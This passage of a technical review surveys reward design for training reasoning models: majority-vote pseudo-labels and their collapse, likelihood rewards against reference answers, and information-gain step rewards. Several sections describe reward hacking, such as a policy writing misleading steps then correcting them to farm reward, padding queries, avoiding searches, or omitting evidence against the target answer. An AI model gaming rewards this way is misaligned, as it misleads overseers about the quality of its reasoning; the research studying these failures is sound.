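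That condition can fail, as in the floating-fish case, so it helps to use a trusted grader some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every tenth training step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. For step labels, an expert could similarly grade some of the rollouts, including some from reasoning steps that the judge rates highly.

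Some checkers sometimes accept wrong answers but never reject correct ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers checkers of this kind that test necessary conditions, such as whether a program passes a few public tests. The paper proposes trusting the rejections and treating accepted answers as unlabelled.

The same approach works for steps. Suppose the kitchen has a budget of £40,000, and the model's plan begins, "Move the kitchen to the other side of the building." A program can check whether each of eight rollouts goes over budget by adding up the prices, and persuasive wording can't change the sum. With such a checker *g* is 0, so the expected label is f + (1 − f)q, which is never lower than the true success rate q. A low label is therefore evidence against the step, at least for this completer, although even if all eight rollouts fail,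 the true success rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. A high label shows only that the plans stay within budget.

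## Majority votes in place of an answer key

Either a judge or agreement among a model's own answers can substitute for the answer key. To measure agreement, the policy answers the same question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-outcome, which replaces the recorded one. Choosing an answer by this vote is called self-consistency, and it did about as well as the PRMs in the best-of-8 tests. Using the vote as a training reward is riskier because the policy then learns from its own unverified answers.

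In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions, without showing them the answers. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the policy writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. The training step then uses 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those that match the most common answer and 0 for the rest. The program takes a new vote each round, so the labels can improve along with the policy.

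The table shows accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and on MATH-500.

| Model | AIME before | AIME after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% | 24.0% | 55.8% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |

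On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on majority votes did nearly as well as a copy trained on the same questions with the answer key. On a third competition set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes, so the model did more than memorize the answers that won those votes. On graduate-level science questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

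Part of the Qwen models' gains may come from memorized test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study they survey, even random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The Llama gains are smaller but still substantial, and they are therefore better evidence for the method.

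### How wrong labels can give right rewards

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 204, and twelve solutions all get it wrong. Two of them give 70, and the other ten each give a different answer. The majority answer is then 70, so the two solutions that gave it are wrongly rewarded. The other ten get 0, as they would with the answer key, so ten of the twelve rewards are right.

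Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". It happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer received only 16.6% of the votes on average, so about 83% of the rewards would have been correct even if every label and every solution had been wrong.

But the 92% overstates the quality of the rewards, because most of it comes from zeros correctly given to wrong answers. Youden's index, J, which is 1 minus the false-negative and false-positive rates, is more informative. When the vote picks a wrong answer, every right solution gets 0, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J equals −*f*, where *f* is the share of wrong solutions that match the winner. A negative J means that training favours wrong solutions over right ones. The scattering of wrong answers keeps *f* small. If the winner has a sixth of the votes, a wrong winner discourages right solutions only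 about a sixth as strongly as a right winner encourages them, so training can make progress even if most labels are wrong.

This protection disappears when the wrong answers agree. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 32 solutions in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Only the last four get the reward that the key would have given, and J is −0.82. With group relative policy optimization, each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.88, and each of the 10 right solutions gets −1.13.

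### What more votes can't fix

A larger vote seems like an obvious remedy, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that it removes only one source of error. They define the population majority as the answer the model would give most often if it could answer endlessly. A vote can go wrong because the population majority is wrong, or because a small sample happens to pick a different answer. Let V be the probability that the sampled winner differs from the population majority. With two possible answers,

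P(vote is wrong) = V if the population majority is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

where *m* is the number of votes and ρ is the chance that a single answer is right. More votes shrink V towards zero. That is good news in the first case and bad news in the second, as the exact probabilities show.

| Votes | Vote is right if ρ = 60% | Vote is right if ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|
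| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more. But you can't tell from the model's answers alone which column of the table a question belongs in, because a large vote typically splits 60 to 40 in both. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, the majority was wrong on 26% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024.

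Wang and colleagues therefore address only the sampling error. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

### An insight that loses the vote

The same error can reverse the label on a single step. Suppose the question is, "A driver goes to a town at 40 miles an hour and comes back at 60. What was the average speed?" The answer is 48, because the slower trip takes longer, but 50 is tempting. Given only the question, 60% of rollouts answer 50 and 40% answer 48. The solution then includes the step, "If the town is 120 miles away, the trip out takes three hours and the trip back takes two." After this step, 80% of rollouts answer 48 and 20% answer 50.

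With an answer key, the step's usefulness is 0.80 − 0.40 = +0.40. But 50 wins the majority vote, and agreement with 50 falls from 0.60 to 0.20 after the step, so the vote-based score is −0.40. Suppose another solution begins with the false rule "The average speed is the average of the two speeds", and every rollout from there ends in 50. That step's vote-based score is +0.40, although its true usefulness is −0.40.

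Holding a new vote after each step doesn't solve this. The winning answer changes from 50 to 48 after the insight, and agreement with the current winner rises from 0.60 to 0.80, for a score of +0.20. But the false rule still scores higher, at +0.40, because the score only measures how much a step increases agreement among the model's answers.

Pooling the rollouts from several points in the solution helps if enough of them start after the insight. With 100 rollouts from before the insight and 100 from after it, the answer 48 wins by 120 votes to 80, and the step gets its true score of +0.40. With 100 rollouts from each of four earlier points and 100 from just after the insight, the answer 50 wins by 260 to 240, and the score is −0.40 again. A late insight is therefore more likely to get the wrong label, even if it is the step that solves the problem.

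### When the consensus collapses

During training, a policy can earn the maximum reward without reasoning. If it answers 7 to every question, all its solutions agree and each gets a reward of 1.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) used the consensus of 16 solutions as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At first, the model performed about as well as one trained on the answer key, but after 150 training steps its performance collapsed because it had learned to write identical wrong answers. The team had more success using votes on whether each step was correct to train a process reward model (PRM) before reinforcement learning began.

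He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why training on votes tends this way. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that give the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training fully optimized the reward from one vote, the share would become

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

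This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor were 2, a share of 40% would grow to 57% after one update, 73% after two and 84% after three. Real updates raise the share by less. But as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share, the policy eventually gives the initial majority answer every time, whether or not it is right.

To test this, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Voting matched or beat the answer key early on, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Nearly every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one of the runs fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps. One would expect such a drop if the wrong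 answers were no longer scattered.

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on a small set of questions avoided the collapse, which may be why TTRL did well on 30 AIME problems. But a small set doesn't always prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues saw TTRL collapse on AIME 2025 with two models that had started out solving less than 1% of it. Their own more cautious method collapsed in the same two cases.

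Zuo and colleagues observed a model outperforming its own initial majority votes, which the theory also seems to rule out. Transfer between questions may explain this, because training on one question can change which answer wins the vote on another. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where the best-rewarded solution was mostly wrong, and it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The reward in this experiment was the model's confidence rather than a vote, but He and colleagues argue that both work by strengthening existing preferences.

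### Correct answers that die out

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' accuracy on each problem as the models trained on majority votes. Overall, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse at 53.8% of the problems, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

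The comparison with the 0.7% makes the method look worse than it is, because that figure counts only problems the model couldn't solve before. Most of the average gain comes from problems it could already solve some of the time, such as one it used to solve half the time and now always solves. The damage also depends heavily on the model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could already solve most of MATH-500, got worse at only 0.8% of the problems.

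On the problems that the Llama model ended up failing, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never by the final third. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the correct answer rarely won again. Lin and colleagues found an early sign of this that doesn't require an answer key. They call it the flip rate, meaning how often the winning answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises while the answers compete, then drops before accuracy does. A drop can show that the vote is settling on one answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

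Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the rewards while the winning answer keeps changing and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Once the votes on a contested problem have settled on one answer, the method skips some of the updates. TTRL-Guard raised the Llama model's average accuracy over four test sets from 24.1% with plain TTRL to 29.2% and cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The two Qwen models gained 3.2 and 2.1 points.

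Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, instead give more weight to solutions whose steps the model wrote with high confidence. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 58.2% to 62.2%. The weighting helps when right answers are less common than wrong ones but the model is more confident in them. If the model is confident in a wrong answer, such as an average speed of 50, the weighting strengthens the mistake. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods with no outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

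### Adding a little outside evidence

A little checking from outside the model can correct much of what the vote gets wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution's vote counts more. In the earlier example, a wrong answer had 18 votes and the right one had 10. If 3 of the 18 and 8 of the 10 pass the check, and each passing vote counts as five, the wrong answer gets 15 + 15 = 30 votes and the right one gets 2 + 40 = 42.

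On AIME 2024, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.4% with plain TTRL to 40.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained little on the easiest problems in MATH-500 (from 95.0% to 95.2%) and more on the hardest (from 47.0% to 49.0%), where wrong majorities are more common.

The check can pass a wrong solution, because a program can carry out a mistaken method correctly. If the solution and the program both average the two speeds, both get 50 and the solution passes. Gupta and Joshi put the check's precision at 25% to 39%, yet the weighted votes beat plain ones in all 15 combinations of model and test set. A check with low precision can still be informative when right solutions are rare. Suppose 10% of solutions are right, and the check passes 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its precision is then 31%, but a right solution is still four times as likely to pass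 as a wrong one. Using the check as a strict filter, however, made the results worse.

Formal proof is a stricter test. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, which selects an answer by majority vote and then tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine test sets, compared with 35.56 when trained with the answer key. The proof checker is extremely reliable, but a program must first translate the question and answer into Lean. A mistranslation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the whole procedure had a precision of 84.5%.

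Developers can also pay for some correct answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi survey, buying labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random. This makes sense because random selection can spend labels on problems where the vote was already right, and those labels change nothing.

Shen and colleagues use their labels on a separate set of questions to train a second model, the rectifier, to judge solutions, with extra weight on popular wrong answers and unpopular right ones. During training on the new questions, the rectifier checks the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common, and if it rejects both, no response gets a reward. On one set of 92,160 responses, this cut wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. False positives fell by 73%, but false negatives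 rose.

Final accuracy was higher than with plain TTRL in all nine configurations tested, but much of the benefit may come from using a stronger model as the rectifier. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy gained 1.0 and 1.3 points on two test sets with a rectifier of its own size, and 3.3 and 4.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter rectifier.

### Free-form answers

Counting votes requires knowing which answers are the same. In mathematics a program can usually decide this, but He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable rules for extracting and comparing answers. For example, if a model writes sixteen letters to a landlord, all sixteen will be different, so each gets one vote and none has a majority.

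One solution is to group answers by meaning. EMPO, a method from He and colleagues, rewards each answer according to the share of answers in its group. But this requires deciding how similar two answers must be to count as the same. If all the letters count as the same because they all ask for a repair, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing. If every difference in wording matters, each letter is again alone in its group.

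How the answers are grouped can decide which one wins. Suppose thirteen investigators report on what killed the fish. Six blame a pesticide, four blame low oxygen, and three blame an algal bloom. An algal bloom can use up the oxygen in the water, so the last two groups may be describing the same event. If their answers count as one explanation, it wins seven to six. If they count as two, the pesticide wins. Deciding whether the answers match takes some knowledge of lakes, so the vote depends on a judge that can be wrong.

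When several answers are good, being the most common doesn't make one of them more correct. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies questions with more than one correct solution and points out that most TTRL methods still rely on how often an answer appears, which conflicts with keeping a variety of good solutions. If a policy writes three equally good kinds of letter 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, a majority vote rewards only the first, and training makes the other two disappear.

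The winner is also likely to be conventional, since the model most often produces what it has learned to treat as typical. Suppose the tenant politely asks for a repair in fourteen of the sixteen letters, and in the other two offers to hire a plumber and deduct the cost from the rent. In some places that offer is lawful and may get the leak fixed sooner, but in others it could put the tenant in arrears. The vote counts against the offer in either place, and also against any step that leads the model to consider it, such as "Check whether local law lets tenants pay for urgent repairs themselves."

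## Reference-answer likelihood and information gain

A vote can't choose among sixteen different letters to a landlord, but a developer may have one good letter that a person wrote. That letter can supply a reward even though it can't serve as an answer key, since hardly any other good letter will match it word for word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can place the reference letter after the policy's reasoning and compute the probability the model assigns to it. Reasoning that makes the letter more probable gets a higher reward, and nobody has to judge whether two letters are equivalent.

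### Rewarding a whole chain

Let *x* be the question, *z* the chain of reasoning that the policy wrote, and *a* the reference answer, with *n* tokens. The probability of the whole reference, p(a | x, z), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. Researchers have built at least four rewards from this:

VeriFree: r = p(a | x, z)

RLPR: r = (1/n) Σₜ p(aₜ | x, z, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

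log-probability: r = log p(a | x, z)

JEPO: r = log [(1/G) Σᵢ p(a | x, zᵢ)], for a group of G chains

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which rewards a chain *z* with p(a | x, z), the probability that the policy gives the reference answer *a* after writing *z*. If only one string counts as right, VeriFree has the same average reward as a checker that demands an exact match, but with less noise. For a chain that leads to the right answer 30% of the time, VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3, while the checker gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. Training with VeriFree raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a separate model as the checker gave 47.0%.

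Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because a product is too sensitive to single words. If a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a different chain raises the first to 0.05, the product grows fivefold while the average moves from 0.54 to 0.55. The first token's probability may be low just because the model would have used a synonym. Trained on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks with RLPR, 52.6% with a rule-based checker, and 49.4% with VeriFree. The RLPR team ran the VeriFree comparison.

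RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The no-reasoning score is the same for every chain in a group, so without clipping it would cancel out when group relative methods subtract the group's average reward. The subtraction therefore matters mainly because clipping gives 0 to any chain that makes the reference less probable than it is with no reasoning.

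JEPO, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a group of chains together by taking the logarithm of the reference's average probability across them. If the reference has a probability of 0.25 after one chain and 0.01 after another, the group's score is −2.9 bits (a bit is a factor of two), whereas the average of the two log-probabilities is −4.3 bits. One bad chain therefore lowers the score less if another chain in the group is good. Each chain's credit is the difference between the group's score with it and without it.

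Training on logarithmic rewards makes chains that lead to the reference answer more likely, but Zhou and colleagues object that it also trains the model to write that answer after whatever chain it produced. If the model's reasoning ends with a total of seven apples when the right answer is six, the log-probability objective still pushes it to answer "six", which may teach it to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree weights this training on the answer by the reference's probability given the chain, so a chain that ends with seven contributes very little.

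### Long answers

VeriFree's reward becomes too small to learn from when the reference answer is long. Suppose the reference letter has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole letter then has a probability of 0.8²⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10²⁰. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.85, the letter becomes nearly 200,000 times more probable, but its probability is still only about 8 in 10¹⁵, and the policy learns nothing from such a small difference. The log-probability, however, rises from −64.4 to −46.9 bits, which is a usable signal.

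An average over token probabilities doesn't vanish, but it can obscure large changes in the few words that matter. Suppose the reasoning affects only five of the answer's 200 tokens, such as those giving the date the leak began and the room it is in, and raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.9. The average rises by 0.02, while the log-probability of the whole answer rises by almost 16 bits.

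In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared all these rewards on four datasets. Two contain mathematics problems with short answers that a program can check. The other two have long reference answers. One is a set of mathematical proofs, and the other is Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with written responses. The team trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters.

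On the short answers, the likelihood rewards did about as well as a checker. When the Llama model always chose its most probable next token, it solved 43.3% of one problem set after training on log-probability and 42.7% after training with the checker. But when it sampled its answers from its own probabilities, log-probability did worse, at 34.7% against 41.4%. Log-probability heavily penalizes a model for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the model learns to spread probability over several answers, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

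The table shows the Llama model's results on the long references. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token of the reference, so lower is better. Reasoning lengths are in tokens and include about five tokens of formatting.

| Training | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: length | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
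| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.57 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. Plain probability clearly fails on long answers, but the evidence against JEPO and average probability is weaker, because their scores in the table are within a few hundredths of log-probability's.

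The last row is a bigger problem for the whole approach. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to write the reference straight after the question, with no reasoning, and none of the rewards beat it on the proofs or on Alpaca. Models trained with the successful rewards matched it by nearly eliminating their reasoning. Their chains also shortened at first on the mathematics problems but later lengthened again, whereas on the proofs and Alpaca they stayed short. This result is awkward for process supervision because the trained model wrote hardly any steps to grade.

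Part of the explanation is that, before this training, the model predicts the reference better straight after the question than after its own chain of reasoning. Among its chains for the same question, shorter ones tended to make the reference more probable, so training favoured them. Penalizing short chains and keeping the model close to its original version each kept the reasoning longer, but the model then predicted the references less well. When a model was taught beforehand to write references after a chain, its reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but it still only matched ordinary fine-tuning.

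The team suggests that a long answer may give the model enough room to reason internally as it writes. The models may also have had too little training, since Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long and eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning with JEPO. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference, which is nearly the same as the reward. Nobody graded the proofs or responses that the models wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have improved them.

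### Dividing the gain among steps

The same calculation can be repeated after every step. The program cuts the chain off after step *t*, puts the reference answer there, and computes how much the step changed its log-probability:

gₜ = log₂ p(a | x, s₁ … sₜ) − log₂ p(a | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

This is the step's information gain towards the reference, in bits. When a program adds up the gains, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the last and the first:

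g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T = log₂ p(a | x, s₁ … s_T) − log₂ p(a | x)

The step gains add up exactly to the gain of the whole chain. Changes in value measured by rollouts add up the same way, because the intermediate values cancel, but the completer in a rollout continues reasoning before it answers. To measure the gain, the model has to answer at once, which takes much less compute because the program only has to score existing text.

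Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.20, 0.05 and 0.40 after the first, second and third steps. The table shows the gains and two ways of clipping them.

| Step | Probability afterwards | Gain | Positive gains only | New highs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | +2 | 4 | 2 |

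If a developer rewards only the positive gains, to avoid discouraging exploration, a chain that gained 2 bits receives 4, because step 3 is rewarded for undoing the damage from step 2. A policy can exploit this rule by writing something misleading and then correcting it. Each time the reference's probability drops from 0.20 to 0.05 and returns to 0.20, the policy receives another 2 bits.

Rewarding only new highs prevents this. Step 3 then gets 1 bit for raising the high from 0.20 to 0.40, and repeating the loop adds nothing. The total always equals the gain from the starting probability to the highest one reached. Here it matches the chain's real gain because the chain ends at its high. If a fourth step dropped the probability to 0.05, the real gain would be −1 bit, but the total under this rule would still be 2 bits, so the rule doesn't penalize a late mistake.

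The idea is older than its use in training. In 2023, Prasad, Saha, Zhou and Bansal used a version of it in ReCEval, a method for evaluating finished chains. ReCEval scores a step's informativeness by how much it helps to predict the chain's own answer, so this score needs no reference answer. A step can therefore score well by making a wrong answer easier to predict, but ReCEval also separately scores whether each step is a correct inference. Later methods mostly replaced the chain's own answer with the reference answer and used the gain as a reward.

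### Certainty about the wrong answer

"Information gain" also has another meaning in this literature, which is a fall in entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is over all the candidate answers:

H = −Σₖ p(aₖ) log₂ p(aₖ)

Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one answer and highest if all answers are equally likely. Calculating it doesn't require a reference answer, which makes it attractive for non-verifiable tasks. But a step can reduce entropy by shifting probability toward a false answer.

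The table gives made-up probabilities before and after two steps in the lake investigation, in the order low oxygen (the true cause), pesticide, disease.

| Step | Before | After | Fall in entropy | Gain towards "low oxygen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads "< 0.1" as a positive pesticide test | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | +1.0 bit | −3 bits |
| Notices that the test was in fact negative | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.6 bits | +2 bits |

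Rewarding a drop in entropy would reinforce the misreading and penalize the correction. Majority voting has the same weakness, since both methods reward the model for being consistent with itself.

*Think or Not?* (2025) tracked entropy and the probability of the right answer in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. In chains that reached the right answer, entropy mostly fell while that probability rose. But on a set of true-or-false logic puzzles, entropy first rose and then fell, possibly because the early steps made the model less overconfident. A reward for falling entropy would have penalized those steps. Entropy was more useful for deciding when to stop. Ending the reasoning once entropy was low enough cut the number of tokens by about half over six benchmarks and raised average accuracy by 1.1%.

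Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, study models that search for documents while they reason. They define information gain as a fall in the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, and show that the gains of successive steps add up to the total fall. But they point out that an entropy reward can be positive when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so in training they reward the gain towards the correct answer instead.

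They also account for differences in wording. The model samples several answers with the retrieved documents and several without, and a second model groups answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the whole group that contains the correct answer. Over seven question-answering benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% with this reward and 29.9% without it. That difference probably overstates the benefit, because 34.6% is from the best of five reward weights. The other four gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no clear trend across the weights.

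### Training with step gains

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual search queries. A query's gain is the log-probability of the right answer given the documents it retrieved, minus the average log-probability given three sets of documents retrieved for other questions. Using other documents as the baseline, rather than an empty page, keeps the length of the text about the same. With an empty page as the baseline, the method did no better than with no gain reward.

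A 3-billion-parameter model trained with IG-Search answered 43.0% of questions exactly right across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% without the gain reward. The reward can help even when every chain in a group ends in a wrong answer, because some chains will still contain better queries than others. Computing the gain increased training time by about 6.4%.

But raw gains worked badly as rewards, so Liang and colleagues adjusted them. When they applied negative gains at full strength, accuracy dropped to 39.1%, below the result with no gain reward, because the model learned to avoid penalties by not searching. They then cut negative gains to a tenth of their size. They also divided each reward by the length of the query, because without this step the model learned to write needlessly long queries that earned more reward.

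The team also ignores small gains, whether positive or negative, partly because of what happened with a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The model could already answer the question. It wrote a sensible query and found a page saying that construction ran from 1887 to 1889. The extra year made the model slightly less sure of 1889, so the query scored −0.24 on the team's scale. The model would have been more confident after reading unrelated documents.

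Gains can also label steps for training a PRM. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compare the right answer with plausible wrong ones:

score = (gain of the right answer) − (average gain of several wrong answers)

The subtraction was essential. Lee and colleagues measured how often a PRM gives a correct step a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. A PRM trained on the full score reached 0.765, and one trained on only the wrong-answer part reached 0.725. One trained on only the right-answer part reached 0.419, which is worse than guessing.

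Lee and colleagues describe this failure as reward hacking, in which the probability of the right answer rises without better reasoning. A simpler cause may be that a step showing the answer is a whole number of about the right size makes many candidates more probable, including the right one, whether or not the step is sound. If the right answer and the wrong ones all gain 2 bits, the contrastive score is 0.

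Producing contrastive labels took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated tokens that rollout labels required. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error, the resulting PRM had an F1 of 34.6, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels and 36.6 for one trained on labels that combine value and progress. PRMs trained on human labels have scored well above all three, although they used different base models and data. The contrastive formula compares the question plus one step with the question alone, leaving out the earlier steps, so its gains don't add up over a chain as the step gains above do.

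Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use gains in the log-probability of the right answer to shorten reasoning. Their method, SWAP, splits a chain into pieces of about 350 tokens and rewards a piece only for raising that log-probability to a new high. If a correct chain is longer than typical for the question, SWAP also applies a length penalty, mostly to the pieces with the smallest gains. Large gains were rare in the chains that the team examined, where only 4% of pieces gained more than 0.5.

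SWAP raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 47.7% to 53.4% and made its responses 64% shorter. The accuracy gain seems to depend on combining step rewards with a check of the final answer. With step rewards and penalties alone, accuracy fell to 45.4%, below that of the untrained model. With only the final-answer check and a length penalty, it was 48.6%. SWAP counts step rewards only in chains that end in the right answer, which also avoids rewarding a chain for early gains that it later loses. Spreading the length penalty evenly over the pieces gave the same 53.4% but longer responses, so targeting pieces with low gains shortened responses without improving accuracy.

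All of these step-level experiments used questions with short, known answers, where a checker was available and usually supplied part of the reward. They show that gains can add detail to an outcome reward, but they are much weaker evidence that gains could replace a checker when the answer is a letter or a plan.

### Gain without support, and support without gain

A gain measures how a step changes a model's predictions, but a step can change them for bad reasons. The simplest case is a chain that states the answer before arguing for it. Suppose a model gives "low oxygen" a probability of 0.40 after reading the lake's case file. Its first step is "The cause is low oxygen", which raises the probability to 0.95, a gain of 1.25 bits. It then works carefully through the absence of pesticide residue and the number of species that died. Together, these later steps can gain at most 0.07 bits, however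 good they are, because the probability can't go above 1.

A developer could remove explicit statements of the answer before computing the gain. That would exclude the bare assertion, but the false rule about floating fish would still produce a large gain. Comparing with wrong answers doesn't help here, because the rule also makes those answers (a pesticide and a disease) less probable, so its contrastive score is even higher.

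The opposite problem is that a necessary step can produce no gain. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. The answer requires one document that identifies the band as Buzzcocks and another that gives Bolton as the place they formed. They found that the two documents together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, because each is most useful to a reader who has the other.

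The credit for each fact therefore depends on the order of the facts. Suppose "Bolton" has a probability of 0.05 at first, 0.06 after only the band's name, 0.08 after only the fact about Bolton, and 0.80 after both.

| Order | Gain from the band's name | Gain from the fact about Bolton | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.26 bits | 3.74 bits | 4 bits |
| Bolton first | 3.32 bits | 0.68 bits | 4 bits |

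The same true sentence is worth 0.26 bits if it comes first and 3.32 bits if it comes second. The total is right in either order, but most of it goes to the step that completes the pair. Steps that define a variable, choose a method or split a problem into cases also get little credit, like the first fact, because they make little difference to a model that has to answer immediately. Rollouts credit such steps more fairly because the model completing the solution can use them before it answers.

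The gain also depends on the model's initial confidence in the right answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.98 before any reasoning, a perfect derivation adds at most about 0.03 bits in total. *Think or Not?* found that such early confidence is common, especially on general-knowledge questions. A student who doesn't know the answer might still learn a great deal from the same derivation.

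Honestly reported evidence can have negative gain, just as it can have negative usefulness. If the step about the farmer's spraying lowers the probability of "low oxygen" from 0.40 to 0.30, it scores −0.42 bits. The policy therefore learns to leave out evidence against the answer it is supposed to reach.

### One reference and many good answers

Likelihood rewards don't need a checker, but they still need a reference answer, and they treat that one answer as the target. In the 200-token letter, a chain that raised the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.85 gained 17.5 bits. It might have done so by working out what the landlord needs to know, or by guessing that the reference opens with the date and closes with thanks. A chain that leads to an equally good letter with the points in a different order makes the reference less probable, so it scores lower.

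For short answers, differences in wording are easier to handle. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", for which the reference is "No" and the policy might write "Quantum physics is not deterministic." They score the policy's answer *b* by whether the chains that make it probable also make the reference probable:

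r(b) = Σⱼ p(b | x, zⱼ) p(a | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ p(b | x, zⱼ)

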